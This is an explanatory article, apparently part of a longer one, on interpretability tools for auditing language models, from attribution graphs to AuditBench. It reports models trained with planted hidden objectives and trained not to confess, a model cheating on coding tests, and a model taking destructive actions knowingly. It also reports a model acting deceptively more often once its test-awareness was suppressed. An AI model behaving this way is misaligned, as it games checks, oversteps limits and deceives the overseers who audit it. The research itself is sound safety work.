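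These results describe individual features in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, not a whole current system. Even at that size, the attention heads' autoencoders contain up to 295,000 features, so a full description with 100 rules per feature would have nearly 30 million rules.

### What the most active examples leave out

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. This method misses absence rules, because texts in which a word suppresses the feature are not among the top examples. Someone who read those examples for the web-address feature would probably label it "end of a web address" and not learn that "twitter" suppresses it. Looking at the nine photographs that most activate an image unit also fails to show what suppresses that unit.

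Friedman and colleagues searched for such words in the weights. For each feature, they took the strongest pair and checked whether the current token gives even more attention to some other feature with a negative value score, which they call a distractor. In the web-address example, "twitter" has an attention score of 0.097, higher than the 0.079 for "://", but its value score is only −0.007, so it suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://".

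Distractors are common, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It puts the share of first-layer features with a distractor at over a quarter in one place and over a third in another, and elsewhere reports distractors for the majority of features. They become more frequent in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained a feature's main pair also contained its distractor.

A high score in the weights doesn't prove that a word has any effect in practice, so the team added the distracting word one to four times at the beginning of texts that activated first-layer features. On average, the features became less active with each copy. This is good evidence that the word has an effect in the first layer, where they ran the test.

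Absence rules could matter a great deal in a safety review. If a feature helps a model refuse dangerous requests, a reviewer would want to know which words suppress it, and those words would not appear in a list of successful refusals.

### Tracing a single answer

An attribution graph describes how features combine to produce one answer to one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

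The first step is to build a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers but replaces the MLP layers with a network of sparse features called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input, whereas an autoencoder rewrites activations at one point in the model. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, had 30 million features.

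The replacement is a rough copy of the original model. The best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as that model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

To study one prompt, they correct the copy by adding an error term wherever its activations differ from the original's and fixing the attention shares at the values the original computed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would produce it however bad the features were.

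The graph links each active feature to the later features it affects. The strength of a link is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting it to the later one. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Adding up all the contributions gives the later feature's input. A program then removes the links and features that contribute least to the answer, and a researcher groups similar features by hand.

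Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributes.

The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap should not have worked so neatly if the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

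Interventions did not always give the predicted result. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one route that estimates the approximate size of the answer and another that works out the last digit. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

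Across many pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected copy and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. A graph is therefore a source of hypotheses, and the most convincing way to test them is to change a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

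### How much of an answer a graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even in those cases they explained only a small part of what the model did.

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained error. Completeness is the share of the input to important parts of the graph that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only routes to the answer that start from the prompt, not from an error term. One example graph from the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Removing nodes to make a graph readable lowers these scores. In another example, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting. Neither score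 measures whether the features have the right labels.

Some failures come from holding the attention shares fixed. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for the correct option's letter but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention layers. Rules like those of Friedman and colleagues address this gap, but nobody has yet combined them into a description of a whole model.

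The errors can also be largest on the prompts that a safety reviewer cares about. In one test, a request for password-stealing software used scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to those words. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

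Graphs normally show only active features, so they also miss cases where a feature's inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and the made-up "Michael Batkin", but choosing such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

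Features may also be narrower than their labels. The team wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. A reviewer who suppressed one "say 'during'" feature and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use such features.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work.

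### What BlockCert certifies

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, takes a different approach and attaches a certificate to a copy of a model's parts. A block is one attention layer together with its MLP layer. For each block, the program works as follows:

1. It runs a set of prompts through the model and records what enters and leaves the block.
2. It copies the block's weights into a plain file format that a short program can run.
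3. It runs the copy on the recorded inputs and measures the difference from the recorded outputs.
4. It writes a certificate with the errors, the prompts used and a digital fingerprint of each file.

A block typically passes if at least 94% of tokens have an error below a small threshold and the copy barely affects the model's predictions. Anyone with the files can repeat the check.

The certificate covers only the listed prompts. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, the harder test had ten prompts totalling 251 tokens. A copy of the whole model predicted these texts as well as the original, as expected, since it has the same weights. Andric attributes the remaining errors to numerical differences between the two programs.

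BlockCert also includes a theorem about how errors in separate blocks add up. If the error in block *i* is at most $\varepsilon_i$, the error in a full model of *n* blocks, numbered from 1, is at most

$$\varepsilon_n + K_n\,\varepsilon_{n-1} + K_n K_{n-1}\,\varepsilon_{n-2} + \dots + K_n K_{n-1}\cdots K_2\,\varepsilon_1$$

$K_j$ limits how much block *j* can magnify a difference in its input. If a block has an error of 0.01 and each of the two blocks after it can at most double a difference, the final error is at most 0.04. Andric checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

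The theorem is sound, but applying it to a real model requires assuming that both the error limits and the limits on magnification hold for every input. BlockCert measures the error limits on a few prompts, and Andric could only estimate the limits on magnification. For five blocks of TinyLlama, the estimates range from 160,000 to 600,000. With a limit of 200,000 for each of the two later blocks, the example's bound rises from 0.04 to 400 million. The largest error Andric measured was 2.13, so the guarantee is far too loose to be useful.

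BlockCert therefore doesn't explain what a block does, and Andric writes that understanding the weights still requires interpretation. But an assessor can use the fingerprints to confirm that the weights under review are the ones that go into service. Mackall and colleagues recommended a similar check for NASA's flight controllers.

The certificates can also document changes to a model. Andric reduced the output of one MLP layer in TinyLlama to a third of its normal strength. By a keyword check, the model then refused 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none, and still answered all 12 harmless ones. The same kind of change had no effect on refusals in Llama-3.2-3B, at least in the three blocks tested.

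### Looking for planted objectives

Researchers can test whether internal inspection finds real problems by planting a fault and asking others to discover it. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing this objective, and three found it. One model and four teams are too few to show which tools helped the teams succeed.

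*AuditBench* makes such comparisons repeatable by replacing the human teams with a language-model agent. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering users. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

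| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many simulated user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus answers from a model pushed towards honesty by altering its activations | 22.3% |

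The three most successful tools need no access to the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. As a group, the five tools that used internal information helped most on models trained on documents and with the weaker method of training against confessing, where success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

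Autoencoder features helped in one case, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, where they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. The features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent asked follow-up questions about these topics. A gap that large would arise by chance in less than 1% of comparisons, but Sheshadri and colleagues selected this case from 56 models because the tool had helped. Two of the tools without access to the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

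In another case, the features were informative but the agent did not use them. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a better investigator might do more with the same features. The autoencoder also predated the planted behaviours, so it may have had no features for some of what the models learned later.

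*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tries to find what an older set of features misses. It subtracts everything that can be explained by features a group of reference models share, then trains a new autoencoder on the remainder. The test used versions of Mistral and Qwen with three absurd planted objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The new features were on average 5 to 22 times as active in texts that showed an objective as in comparison texts. Suppressing them while the model generated its answer removed the planted behaviour completely.

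That is a strong result, but the test used prompts already known to trigger the behaviour. An auditor who can produce such prompts has mostly found the problem. Discovering the dessert behaviour is harder for an auditor who doesn't know to ask about food.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have started to use these methods on their own new models and to report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic tried attribution graphs and autoencoder features in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It also tried activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

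In April 2026, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". A reviewer can search transcripts for passages where these features are active, even if the model's text looks harmless.

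The search finds only features that somebody has labelled. At 30 seconds each, a person would need 250,000 hours to label the 30 million features in the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder. Programs can suggest labels faster, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. With so many features, some will also be more active in a handful of bad transcripts by chance, as with the activations in Prophecy's CLIP trial.

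Readers can also infer more from a feature's label than the evidence supports. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If features associated with wrongdoing are active during such an action, the model is evidently representing something about wrongdoing. Finding out whether that representation affects the action requires changing the features and observing what happens.

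When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7, also in April 2026, it suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and the model behaved deceptively more often. This suggests that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. Altering activations can also disrupt a model in other ways, so a reviewer should compare the result with the effect of same-sized changes in random directions, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches between X-rays.
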